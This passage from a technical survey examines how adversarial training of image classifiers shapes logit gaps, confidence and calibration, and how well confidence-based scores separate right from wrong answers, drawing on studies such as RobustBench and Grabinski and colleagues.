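where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean for the positive class, $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, and $\delta_i$ is how far the attacker's best strategy moves that mean towards the other class. For the strong feature, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker uses the whole budget of 0.2, so the weight is $2 \times 0.8 / 0.25 = 6.4$. For a weak feature, whose mean is only 0.1, a shift of that size already makes the two classes identical, so the weight is zero. The best classifier under attack therefore has a logit of $6.4s$ and ignores all 1,000 weak features.

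| | Best classifier for clean data | Best classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean clean logit for the positive class | 28 | 6.4 |
| Largest shift an attack can cause | 41.6 | 1.28 |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 99.99% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy on attacked inputs | 3.5% | 94.5% |

The robust model's mean logit is about 4 times smaller than the standard model's, but the attacker's effect on it is more than 30 times smaller. When an attack fools the robust model, its confidence in the wrong class is at most 78%.

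### Gaps and gradients in trained networks

Shafahi and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They used a linear estimate of the smallest budget that changes an image's class, which divides the logit gap by the gradient gap. The logit gap is the true class's lead over a rival, and the gradient gap is the L1 norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. A network can raise this ratio by widening the logit gap or by having smaller gradients. It can also raise it by having similar gradients for the two classes, so that a change that lowers the true class's logit also lowers the rival's.

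Adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The gradient gap shrank far more, so the ratio of the logit gap to the gradient gap rose. The gradients also became slightly more aligned. Training against a stronger attack shrank the logits more than training against a weak one, but the overall shrinkage of the logits was too small to explain all of the narrowing in the gaps.

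The previous section's linear estimate of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy (55.0%) is close to the measured figures (56.2% and 55.6%), but the paper elsewhere reports those figures as accuracy under a one-step attack, which itself relies on linearity. Under 20 steps of PGD, a stronger attack, the network's accuracy was 45.84% and 46.90%, so the estimate is eight or nine percentage points too high. The network is still more robust than standard networks, which have almost no accuracy left under strong attacks.

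Other measurements suggest that robust models are less sensitive to changes in their input. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) estimated local Lipschitz constants, which bound the change in a network's output relative to the change in its input, and found smaller ones after adversarial training than after ordinary training. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public leaderboard and collection of robust models, reports that standard networks are much less smooth than robust ones of the same architecture. Neither comparison is enough on its own, because dividing all the logits by ten also divides the Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves the same images vulnerable. The ratio of Shafahi and colleagues avoids this problem because rescaling changes its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

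### Why larger gaps survive attack

Seguin and colleagues compared the logits of standard and robust ResNet-18 networks, using three random seeds for each kind. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks classified 94.5% of test images correctly when the images were clean and none under two strong attacks, while the robust networks classified 74.0% and 41.5% correctly. The robust networks' logit gaps are most often near zero and seldom exceed five, whereas the standard networks' gaps are much larger and spread almost symmetrically around their average.

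For images that the network cannot protect, the loss may push the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong logit towards zero. Suppose an attack can always reduce an image's gap by 1.5 times its clean value. The wrong class then ends up ahead by half the clean gap, so the loss is lowest when the clean gap is zero. This can only be a tendency, because a network cannot set each image's gap independently.

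Yet within a robust network, images with larger gaps are more likely to survive an attack. Seguin and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since robust networks have smaller gaps than standard ones. Both findings can hold because robustness depends on sensitivity as well as the gap. Suppose an attack can lower any gap by 40 in a standard network and by 2 in a robust one. A gap of 15 is then too small to protect an image in the standard network. In the robust network, a gap of 3 is enough, but a gap of 1 is not. Gaps are therefore informative within a network if its sensitivity is similar for different images, but misleading for comparing networks whose sensitivities differ greatly.

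Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the relation within each of 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each test image, they used an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and compared the size of that change with the logit gap on the clean image. In 30 of the networks, the rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85, where 1 means the two orders are identical. The gap also separated images that an attack could flip within 8 brightness levels from those it could not, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98.

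The other two networks had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, and AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.83. Both came from methods designed to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation did not depend on how robust a network was, so a network that scores well under attack may still have uninformative gaps. They also stress that the gap predicts whether an answer is fragile, not whether it is right. A misclassified image can be close to the boundary or far from it.

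Low sensitivity explains only part of this relation. If the gap can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, an image with a gap of $g$ must be at least $g/L$ from the boundary. But an image with a small gap may also be far from the boundary, because the gap may change very slowly around that image. The strong correlations show that this is uncommon in most of the networks tested.

In an appendix, Seguin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the difference between networks. They replace a network's logits with simplified ones, approximate its response to a one-step attack, and derive that the attack narrows the gap by an amount that grows with the square of the gap. Networks with large gaps would then lose a larger fraction of the gap. This prediction matches the direction of the observed difference, but it cannot hold for networks that differ only in scale. Doubling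 every logit doubles both the gap and the effect of any change to the input, while the derivation predicts a fourfold effect. The fourfold effect would have to come from other differences between the networks or from the approximations.

### Training errors and late training

The robust networks' logits differ from the standard networks' logits in more than size. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images in each class by confidence. On average, 11.8% of images had very different ranks in a standard and a robust network, compared with about 1.1% for two robust networks. Robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds, while standard networks were confident about a more varied set of images.

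Seguin and colleagues used distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", to test which parts of the logits matter. The students trained only on clean images. Those that copied all ten logits of a robust teacher had 30.4% accuracy under attack. When the researchers kept the teacher's top logit in place for each image but shuffled the others among the remaining classes, accuracy under attack dropped to 13.3%.

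They then corrected the teacher's mistakes on the training images by swapping the logits of the predicted and true classes. The students' accuracy on clean images rose to 92.1%, but their accuracy under attack fell to 0.1%. The teacher's mistakes therefore seem to contain information about which classes look alike, and this information helps a student become robust. Another set of students learned the robust teacher's logit values, but with the classes ranked in a standard teacher's order. Their accuracy under attack was zero, even though the gaps between their target logits were exactly as small as a robust network's.

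If errors on attacked training images keep the logits small, the logits should grow once the network learns to classify those images correctly. This is roughly what happened late in training. The researchers trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. After epoch 100, the robust networks' logit gaps on training images became very similar to those of standard networks. On test images, the gaps stayed small, with most close to zero, and the networks remained robust.

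The probable reason is overfitting. If the network has memorised how to resist attacks on its training images, little stops the logits on those images from growing further, but the resistance does not carry over fully to new images. Distillation results support this explanation. Students of a robust teacher from epoch 20 reached almost 40% accuracy under attack, while students of the same kind of teacher from epoch 200 had none. The late teachers were still robust, but their outputs on the training images no longer showed which images were hard. Robust networks therefore typically have small logits on new images, but their logits on training images may be no smaller than a standard network's.

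### The best output under attack

Ledda and colleagues derive under-confidence from the training objective. If an input's label is A with probability $z$ and B otherwise, and a two-class model gives A probability $\alpha$, then the average loss without an attacker is $-z\log\alpha-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha)$. This loss is lowest when $\alpha=z$, so the best standard model is calibrated.

Now suppose that the attacker can always lower the probability of the true label by $\beta$, which the paper calls the attack strength. If the label is A, the model's probability for A drops to $\alpha-\beta$. If the label is B, its probability for B drops to $1-\alpha-\beta$. The average loss becomes

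$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta} = \frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

and solving for $\alpha$ gives the best output on the clean input:

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

After an attack on an input labelled A, the probability of A is lower by $\beta$, which simplifies to $z(1-2\beta)$.

For $z=0.95$ and $\beta=0.3$, the adversarially trained model's best clean output gives A a probability of $0.95-0.3\times0.9=0.68$, compared with 0.95 in a standard model. When the attack succeeds, the probability of A falls to $0.95\times0.4=0.38$, so the model gives the wrong class, B, only 0.62. A's logit exceeds B's by 0.75 before the attack, compared with 2.94 in the standard model, and B's exceeds A's by 0.49 afterwards.

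In general, the formula shrinks the clean output's distance from 50% by a factor of $1-2\beta$. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained classifier's output always has at least as much entropy as a standard classifier's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, and is zero when one class has all of it.

The formula requires $\beta$ to be below one half, because $\alpha-\beta$ and $1-\alpha-\beta$ must both be positive. It also does not guarantee low confidence on fooled inputs. At $\beta=0.45$, the best clean output is 54.5%, but an attack lowers it to 9.5%, so the model is 90.5% confident in the wrong class. A fooled model has low confidence only if the attack has a limited effect on the output, and the size of that effect is an assumption of the theorem.

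The theorem's conclusion depends most on the assumption that $\beta$ is fixed. An attack moves the logits, and the same shift in a logit changes a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%. Suppose instead that the attacker can always shift the logit gap between A and B by exactly 1. For $z=0.95$, the lowest average loss then comes from a clean output of 98.0%, which an attack on an input labelled A reduces to 94.8%. Against this attacker, the best model is more confident than a standard model, which is the opposite of the theorem's conclusion.

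Scaling up the logits usually doesn't protect a real network, because it also scales up the attacker's effect on them. If an attack can shift the logit gap by more than its clean value, however large that value is, the loss is lowest at a gap of zero. The theorem's conclusion then holds again, but here it holds because the logits become more sensitive as they grow.

The formula is also wrong when the label is certain. If a photograph plainly shows a frog, $z$ is 1 and the second term of the loss vanishes. The remaining term, $-\log(\alpha-\beta)$, keeps falling as $\alpha$ rises, so the best clean output is 1, but the formula gives $1-\beta$, or 0.7 in the example. For any $z$ slightly below 1, the derivation does cap the output at 0.7, because at any higher output an attack on the rare input labelled B would reduce B's probability to zero and make the loss infinite. Softmax probabilities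 never reach zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of another label would not affect a real network this much.

The derivation also assumes unlimited data, in which each input occurs many times with its labels in the right proportions. The formula fails when each input occurs only once, with one label, as almost every photograph in a real training set does. Ambiguous labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the low confidence of robust image models.

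Bhagoji and colleagues derive a limit on confidence under attack that applies even when labels are unambiguous. In their two-class analysis, two examples with different labels conflict if an attacker could turn both into the same image. The model must give that image one pair of probabilities, so the worst-case probabilities of the two true labels cannot add up to more than 1. If the examples are equally common and have no other conflicts, the model can do no better than 50% for each. For an example without conflicts, the true label can keep a probability of 1 under attack.

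Such conflicts may be rare at the usual budgets, because *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a wide separation between classes. Without conflicts, the lowest possible loss under attack is zero, and approaching it would require large logits. However, Bhagoji and colleagues found that robust training does not reach the lowest possible loss, particularly at larger budgets. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that robust classifiers that generalise well are hard to learn, and emphasises the amount of training data. The small logits of robust models therefore probably result from errors that current training fails to remove, rather than errors that the data make unavoidable.

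With more than two classes, an attacker can also choose which wrong class to promote, which the formula does not cover. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that they treat only two classes and assume that training reaches an equilibrium. They present the theory as a guide for research, which seems right because it identifies a real influence on confidence but cannot predict how confident a particular network will be.

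### Under-confidence on clean images

Adversarial training also makes robust models under-confident on clean images, because cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration on its training data, and those data are attacked images, on which the model is less accurate. In the artificial task, the robust classifier's logit is $6.4s$, which equals the log odds of the positive class given the strong feature on attacked inputs. On clean inputs, those log odds are $8s$. When $s$ is 0.25 on a clean input, the classifier's confidence is 83%, but its answer is right 88% of the time.

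*RobustBench* found under-confidence in most of its CIFAR-10 models that resist attacks with a capped change to each pixel. The temperature that minimised their calibration error was usually below 1, which means their logits were too small. Before any rescaling, their expected calibration error averaged 21% and reached 70% in one model, compared with 4% for a standard network. Choosing the best temperature for each model removed much, but not all, of this difference.

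Ledda and colleagues examined 23 models, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. They used a signed calibration error, which gives under-confidence and over-confidence opposite signs. On clean images, 21 of the models were under-confident, by between 6 and 39 percentage points, and the other two were over-confident by one point. This extends the result to ImageNet, but it is not independent confirmation because both studies drew their models from the same collection.

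They also measured how much an attacker could change a model's uncertainty. For 8,000 images from each dataset, they used 150 steps of PGD to minimize the entropy of the output, then to maximize it, and took the difference between the two. The attack budgets were 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

| | Maximum possible entropy | Average range, narrowest model | Average range, widest model |
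|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (14 models) | 2.30 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet (8 models) | 6.91 | 1.35 | 2.27 |

The table omits one CIFAR-10 model with a range of 0.15 because its design makes gradient-based attacks unreliable. The model with the widest CIFAR-10 range is one of the two networks whose gaps predicted fragility poorly in tests by Ngnawé and colleagues.

Even after the attack that lowers entropy, only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 4 of the 8 ImageNet models were over-confident. But the comparison includes no standard models, so the ranges do not show how much adversarial training narrowed them. A narrow range can also mean that a model is unsure about everything. The CIFAR-10 model with a range of 0.34 was the most under-confident of all on clean images, by 39 points.

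Grabinski and colleagues agree that robust models are less confident on clean images, but their calibration figures conflict with RobustBench's. They report an average expected calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones, while RobustBench's figures are 0.04 and 0.21. The 0.67 is also hard to reconcile with their own finding that standard models are highly confident. If a model's accuracy on clean images is above 90% and its confidence is close to 100%, the two cannot differ by 67 percentage points. RobustBench's figure for standard models is therefore more plausible, and standard models are usually better calibrated than robust ones on clean images.

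Robust models are not always under-confident. *RobustBench* found one over-confident robust model in its main comparison, which Ding and colleagues had trained to maximise its margins. Some models trained to resist changes limited in overall length, rather than at each pixel, were better calibrated than a standard network, but this advantage disappeared once each model used its best temperature.

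## Robust and standard models compared on their errors

A robust model's low confidence when it is fooled is a useful warning only if the model is more confident when it is right. In the largest direct comparison, Grabinski and colleagues paired 71 robust image classifiers with standard networks of the same architecture and recorded each network's confidence in its right and wrong answers. On images attacked with PGD, the standard networks were, on average, more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust networks' confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On clean images, confidence did this about equally well for both kinds of network.

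### The 71 pairs

The robust networks, 49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet, came from the RobustBench leaderboard for attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount. For the two CIFAR datasets, the researchers trained the standard counterparts themselves for 125 epochs. Their training recipe worked poorly on ImageNet, so for that dataset they used standard networks published by others.

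The paired networks differ in more than adversarial training. None of the standard CIFAR networks were trained on external data, even when their robust counterparts were. In one CIFAR-10 pair, the robust network is more accurate on clean images than the standard one, at 92.2% against 87.9%. A difference in confidence within a pair may therefore partly reflect the data or other parts of the training recipe.

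The standard networks' weight decay may also have mattered, because weight decay restrains the growth of logits. It was 0.01, 20 times the value Grabinski and colleagues used for a group of their own robust networks. The standard networks may therefore be less confident than they would be with weaker weight decay, in which case the comparison understates the difference between standard and robust models.

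The researchers tested the networks on clean images, on images altered by PGD or the Square attack, and, for CIFAR-10, on images with common corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. Square is a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs and tries random changes within the budget until the predicted class changes. Because adversarial training normally uses gradient-based attacks like PGD, the researchers treated Square as a test of how well robustness carries over to an unfamiliar attack.

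### Confidence under PGD

Under PGD attack, the standard CIFAR-10 networks were roughly 4% to 18% accurate. Their average confidence was lower on the inputs they classified correctly than on those they misclassified.

A likely reason is that when an image survives an attack, the correct class leads only by what remains of the clean margin. Suppose a standard model has two classes and clean margins spread evenly between 0 and 12, and the attack always lowers the margin by 11. One image in twelve survives, with a lead of at most 1, while the wrong class leads by up to 11 on the others. The AUROC is about 0.05, which means a wrong answer almost always has higher confidence than a correct one.

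If a robust model's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the attack lowers them by 1.5, the model still classifies five in eight images correctly. Its correct answers then lead by up to 2.5, and its wrong answers by no more than 1.5. The AUROC is 0.70.

This example is too simple to predict the measured values. It implies that the ranking reverses whenever accuracy under attack falls below 50%. But the robust CIFAR-100 networks classified only about 22% to 36% of attacked images correctly, and their confidence could still be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. With 100 classes, several wrong classes can have nearly equal top scores, which keeps confidence low on many errors.

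Grabinski and colleagues give AUROCs for six CIFAR-10 networks, two standard and four robust:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, standard | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-18 variant, robust | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 variant, robust, modified pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Wide ResNet, robust | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
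| Wide ResNet, robust, learnable activation | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Under PGD, the first standard network gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only 9% of comparisons. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.91 under PGD but 0.10 on clean images, so the reversal would help only someone who knew that PGD had altered every image. The paper does not specify whether the right answers in the two attack columns come from attacked or clean images, so the exact values are less informative than the contrast between the networks.

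In the standard networks, confidence failed completely as a detector of PGD attacks when right answers on clean images were compared with wrong answers on attacked ones. In the robust networks, a simple confidence threshold could catch many of the successful attacks.

The robust networks in this comparison preserve the ranking, but other forms of adversarial training may not. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) benchmarked models that are allowed to abstain and found several methods that raised accuracy under attack but made the ranking of errors worse.

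### Clean images and common corruptions

Robust networks were also less confident in their mistakes on clean images, but their confidence was no better at identifying those mistakes. In the table, both standard networks have a higher clean AUROC than any robust network of the same architecture, though the differences are small. Averaged over all the CIFAR models, the two kinds ranked errors about equally well, with the standard ones slightly ahead. Robust networks are also less confident in their right answers, so lower confidence in errors does not necessarily widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

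Two unusual designs were much less confident than the other models, in both their standard and robust versions. One fixes the length of the features and of the last layer's weights, which limits how large the logits can get. The other combines three pretrained networks. Both were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so low confidence can come from the architecture alone, without making errors easier to find.

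On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the robust networks were much less over-confident than their standard counterparts for every type of corruption. They also tended to rank errors better, except on fog and on changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, where they ranked them worse. All four alter the colours or tones of the whole image. Training against small changes to each pixel may not prepare a network for such changes, though the study did not test this explanation.

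### The Square attack

The robust networks lost most of their advantage under the Square attack, and Grabinski and colleagues conclude that these networks overfit the attacks seen in training. Standard networks detected successful Square attacks almost as well as robust ones did. On the CIFAR datasets, standard networks also classified more of the attacked images correctly, which surprised the researchers.

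The accuracies give reasons to doubt this interpretation. Grabinski and colleagues list the accuracy of ten CIFAR-100 pairs:

| | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61–80% | 6–14% | 55–65% |
| Robust | 54–70% | 22–36% | 25–37% |

The robust networks' accuracy was almost the same under Square as under PGD. If they had learned to resist only gradient-based attacks, they should have done worse under Square. The comparison between robust and standard networks changed because Square fooled the standard networks on far fewer images than PGD did.

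On ImageNet, by contrast, Square reduced a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5% with a budget of 4 brightness levels, while the five robust networks kept between 42% and 61%. All five were more accurate under Square than under PGD. These results are hard to reconcile with those on CIFAR, where the standard networks' resistance to Square may come from how the researchers ran the attack.

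Square's stopping rule may also explain the standard networks' better error ranking. Unlike PGD, Square stops as soon as the answer changes, so its successful adversarial images should lie close to the decision boundary, where even a standard network has low confidence. Many of the standard networks' errors under Square were probably also images they already misclassified before the attack, and confidence ranks ordinary errors fairly well.

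The AUROCs in the table of six networks do not suggest that the robust networks' ranking fails under Square either. All four robust networks scored at least 0.97, against 0.83 and 0.91 for the standard ones. The paper states in one passage that robust models can better predict whether they are right under Square, but in its discussion it calls the two kinds equally able. The safest conclusion is that standard models' confidence is a much better signal under Square than under PGD. Whether robust models overfit their training attacks remains open, because testing this would require an unfamiliar attack that also maximises the loss.

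On ImageNet, the researchers compared the rankings with precision–recall curves. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and when a model accepts every answer, this equals its accuracy. A more accurate model therefore starts with an advantage unrelated to its confidence. The standard ImageNet network got 0.00% of PGD images right, so it had no right answers to rank. Its curve was best on clean images and less reliable under attack, but the researchers declined to generalise from only five robust networks.

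### What the calibration figures measure

The study's figures for expected calibration error (ECE) seem to favour robust networks strongly on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. Grabinski and colleagues report these averages:

| | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, robust | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

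The accuracies of the individual networks add to the doubt, raised in the previous section, about the ECE of 0.67 for standard networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. The least accurate network classified 76.3% of clean images correctly, and all the others classified more than 85% correctly. Over-confidence could therefore account for an ECE of at most 0.24 in the least accurate network and less than 0.15 in the others.

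The three ECE figures for the standard CIFAR-10 networks are also suspiciously similar. PGD cut the networks' accuracy from around 90% to less than 20%. If their confidence stayed high, the gap between confidence and accuracy, which ECE measures, should have become much larger.

The figures for the standard networks may actually be over-confidence, the mean confidence on wrong answers, for which 0.67 would be unremarkable. In an early version of the paper, the CIFAR-10 charts labelled "ECE" have the same vertical ranges as those labelled "over-confidence" for all three types of image, as they would if both showed the same numbers. But this explanation fits the robust networks less well, because their clean figure of 0.19 is close to the 0.21 that *RobustBench* reports for ordinary ECE.

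The paper's formula allows another reading. It raises each difference between confidence and accuracy to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. Ordinary ECE uses $p = 1$. A very large $p$ would give roughly the single largest difference, which can be big even in an accurate model. The paper does not state which $p$ it used, and its appendix offers no other formula. The software package that Grabinski and colleagues released is described as a collection of models, with no mention of how to compute ECE. The comparison of 0.67 with 0.19 is therefore not sound evidence that robust models are better calibrated on clean images.

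Even a correctly computed ECE can be misleading when accuracy is below 50%. Take two models with 100 classes:

- Model C is right on 10% of attacked images. Its confidence is 0.1 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.27 and its AUROC is 0.
- Model D is right on 40% of attacked images. Its confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.34 and its AUROC is 1.

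Model C has the better ECE, although Model D is more accurate and its confidence identifies every error. Low confidence on mostly wrong answers may also explain why the standard CIFAR-100 networks have a slightly lower ECE than the robust ones under PGD, even though the standard networks tend to be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right.

The CIFAR-100 figures also imply that those standard networks had an average confidence of at most about 36% under PGD, provided that these figures are ordinary ECE. Their accuracy was at most 14% and their average ECE was 0.22, and average confidence can exceed accuracy by no more than the ECE. This is far below the near-certainty that standard models often show when fooled. Grabinski and colleagues also observed that standard networks became less confident on the harder task. A standard model's confidence can therefore be a poor guide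 to its errors under attack even when it is not high.

### Easily attacked images

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, instead compared images within a single network. They asked whether the images that are easiest to attack are also those on which confidence is least reliable before any attack. They studied three standard networks, one each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For every test image, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a small change that altered the network's answer. They sorted the images by the size of that change, divided them into ten equal groups and compared the network's confidence with its accuracy on the unaltered images in each group.

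Accuracy and confidence both rose as the images became harder to attack, but confidence was higher than accuracy throughout. The difference was generally largest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the most resistant ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because the network was relatively well calibrated on the images easiest to attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that more training data and less overfitting may explain this.

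Steep logits could connect a network's over-confidence to its vulnerability to attack, since a network can be confident about an image close to the decision boundary only if its logits change quickly there. However, part of the association would appear even without this connection, because easily attacked images include more of the network's ordinary errors, and a network that is confident almost everywhere will be most over-confident where its accuracy is lowest.

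Qin and colleagues also used the pattern to improve training. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to something slightly smaller and spreads the rest over all the classes. In their version, the amount depends on how easy an image is to attack. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy on held-out images of similar difficulty. If confidence is too high, they lower the target for that group in proportion to the difference:

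$$\tilde p \leftarrow \tilde p - \alpha\,(\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc})$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the target for the true class and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, confidence is 90% and accuracy is 70%, the target falls by 0.02.

The method produced better calibration than earlier forms of label smoothing, especially on corrupted images. It uses attacks only to sort the images, and the network still trains on unaltered ones. Better calibration on easily attacked images therefore does not require adversarial training. The analysis covers only standard networks, so it cannot show whether robust networks are better calibrated on the images that remain easy to attack.

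### Pooling, activation functions and newer architectures

Some robust networks separated right from wrong answers better than others, and Grabinski and colleagues attribute part of this difference to two components, downsampling and the activation function. Downsampling shrinks the grid of features as it passes through the layers. Keeping only some of the values can make fine patterns look like coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Frequency low cut pooling reduces aliasing by keeping only the low-frequency part of the features. The activation function transforms each unit's output. Most networks use ReLU, but one robust model learned the shape of its activation function during training.

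The robust network with modified pooling had high confidence in its right answers and low confidence in its wrong ones, with little variation within each group. Its AUROC under PGD was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a robust network of the same architecture with ordinary pooling. The two networks were also trained differently, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. In a more direct comparison, the researchers used adversarial training with several pooling methods, and frequency low cut pooling had the highest AUROC under both PGD and Square. They also trained ten networks from different random starts and saw the same separation of confidences. However, the evidence comes mainly from one small architecture, and Grabinski and two of her co-authors helped develop the pooling method.

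The evidence for activation functions is weaker because it comes from a single model. That model had an AUROC of 0.98 under PGD, compared with 0.96 for an adversarially trained network of similar design with ReLU. The paper calls this a sparse basis for conclusions. On corrupted images, neither component made more than a marginal difference.

All 71 robust networks in the study are convolutional, either ResNets or close relatives, so the same pattern may not hold for robust vision transformers or for robust models that learn from images paired with text. On ordinary images, Minderer and colleagues found large differences in calibration between families of architectures. A robust transformer might well have low confidence in its errors, since adversarial training penalises confident errors in any architecture, but how well its confidence ranks those errors has to be measured separately.

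## How well logits rank errors on ordinary inputs

On unattacked inputs, softmax confidence ranks a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones fairly well, usually with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.95 on image benchmarks. The largest logit generally ranks them less well. Researchers proposed it for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and a score that does this well may still be poor at finding ordinary mistakes.

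### Five scores from the same logits

Besides softmax confidence and the logit gap, three other scores are common. The maximum logit is simply the largest raw score. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. Energy, which *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed for recognising unfamiliar inputs, is

$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

at a temperature of 1. Large logits give low energy, so the confidence score is the negative of the energy, known as the log-sum-exp of the logits.

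These scores can disagree about which of two answers is safer:

| Score | Logits (12, 11, 0) | Logits (6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| Logit gap | 1 | 6 |
| Entropy (lower is more certain) | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Maximum logit | 12 | 6 |
| Log-sum-exp | 12.3 | 6.0 |

Softmax confidence, the gap and entropy all favour the answer with logits (6, 0, 0), while the maximum logit and log-sum-exp favour the other. An exact relation connects three of the scores:

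$$\log p_{\max} = z_{\max} - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits, which the maximum logit and the energy retain.

Whether that level helps depends on what the user wants to detect. A photograph of a dog that looks like a wolf could produce logits of 12 for wolf and 11 for dog. The maximum logit is high because the image contains strong evidence of familiar features, but the network's answer could easily be wrong. A photograph of an object from no known class might instead produce weak logits for every class, which the user could detect from the low maximum logit.

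### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated these as two separate tasks and tested softmax confidence on both. For errors on ordinary test images, they reported:

| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
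| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

Confidence was usually higher on right answers than on wrong ones, though it was far too high on wrong answers to be read as a probability of being right. On text tasks, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence ranged from 0.82 for judging film reviews to 0.96 for labelling parts of speech in news articles.

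When errors are rare, even a ranking with a high AUROC flags many right answers along with the wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured the area under the precision–recall curve for finding errors, which is roughly the average share of flagged answers that are wrong. On CIFAR-10, where about one answer in twenty was wrong, it was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random flagging.

Softmax confidence also detected many unfamiliar inputs. It separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The digit network's confidence averaged 91% on random noise, but it was usually higher on real digits, which gave an AUROC of 0.90. Detection was much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on news text averaged 93% confidence on weblogs, and its confidence separated them from news with an AUROC of only 0.61.

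In later work on unfamiliar inputs, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit outperformed earlier methods on all its large-scale tasks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, explains that the energy score is appealing because it preserves the size of the logits, which softmax normalises away.

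Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that much of this research has the stated aim of detecting a classifier's failures but tests something else. A standard test of unfamiliar-input detection rewards a score for flagging unusual images and keeping usual ones, whether or not the classifier was right. Their benchmark instead compared scores by how many errors they left undetected. It covered six datasets and several kinds of change, including image corruptions, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

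They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all possible thresholds. Lower is better, and the measure reflects both the classifier's accuracy and its ranking of errors. These are some of the results for convolutional networks, multiplied by 1,000:

| Training data and test inputs | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
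| Wildlife camera photographs, ordinary test set | 62.3 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test set | 70.2 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 289 | 312 |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 321 | 270 |
| House numbers, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 55.1 | 52.2 |

The maximum logit was better mainly when the test set included classes from a very different source. It lost much of its advantage when the new classes resembled the old ones, and it was usually worse on errors involving known classes. None of the more elaborate methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range of failures.

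They also found that softmax confidence can seem worse at ranking errors than it is, because computers round near-certain confidences to exactly 1, so those answers can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer's AUROC was 0.859 with 32-bit softmax outputs and 0.949 with 64-bit ones. The convolutional network was less certain, and its AUROC barely changed. Dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax also reduces the rounding problem.

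### Comparisons from 2026

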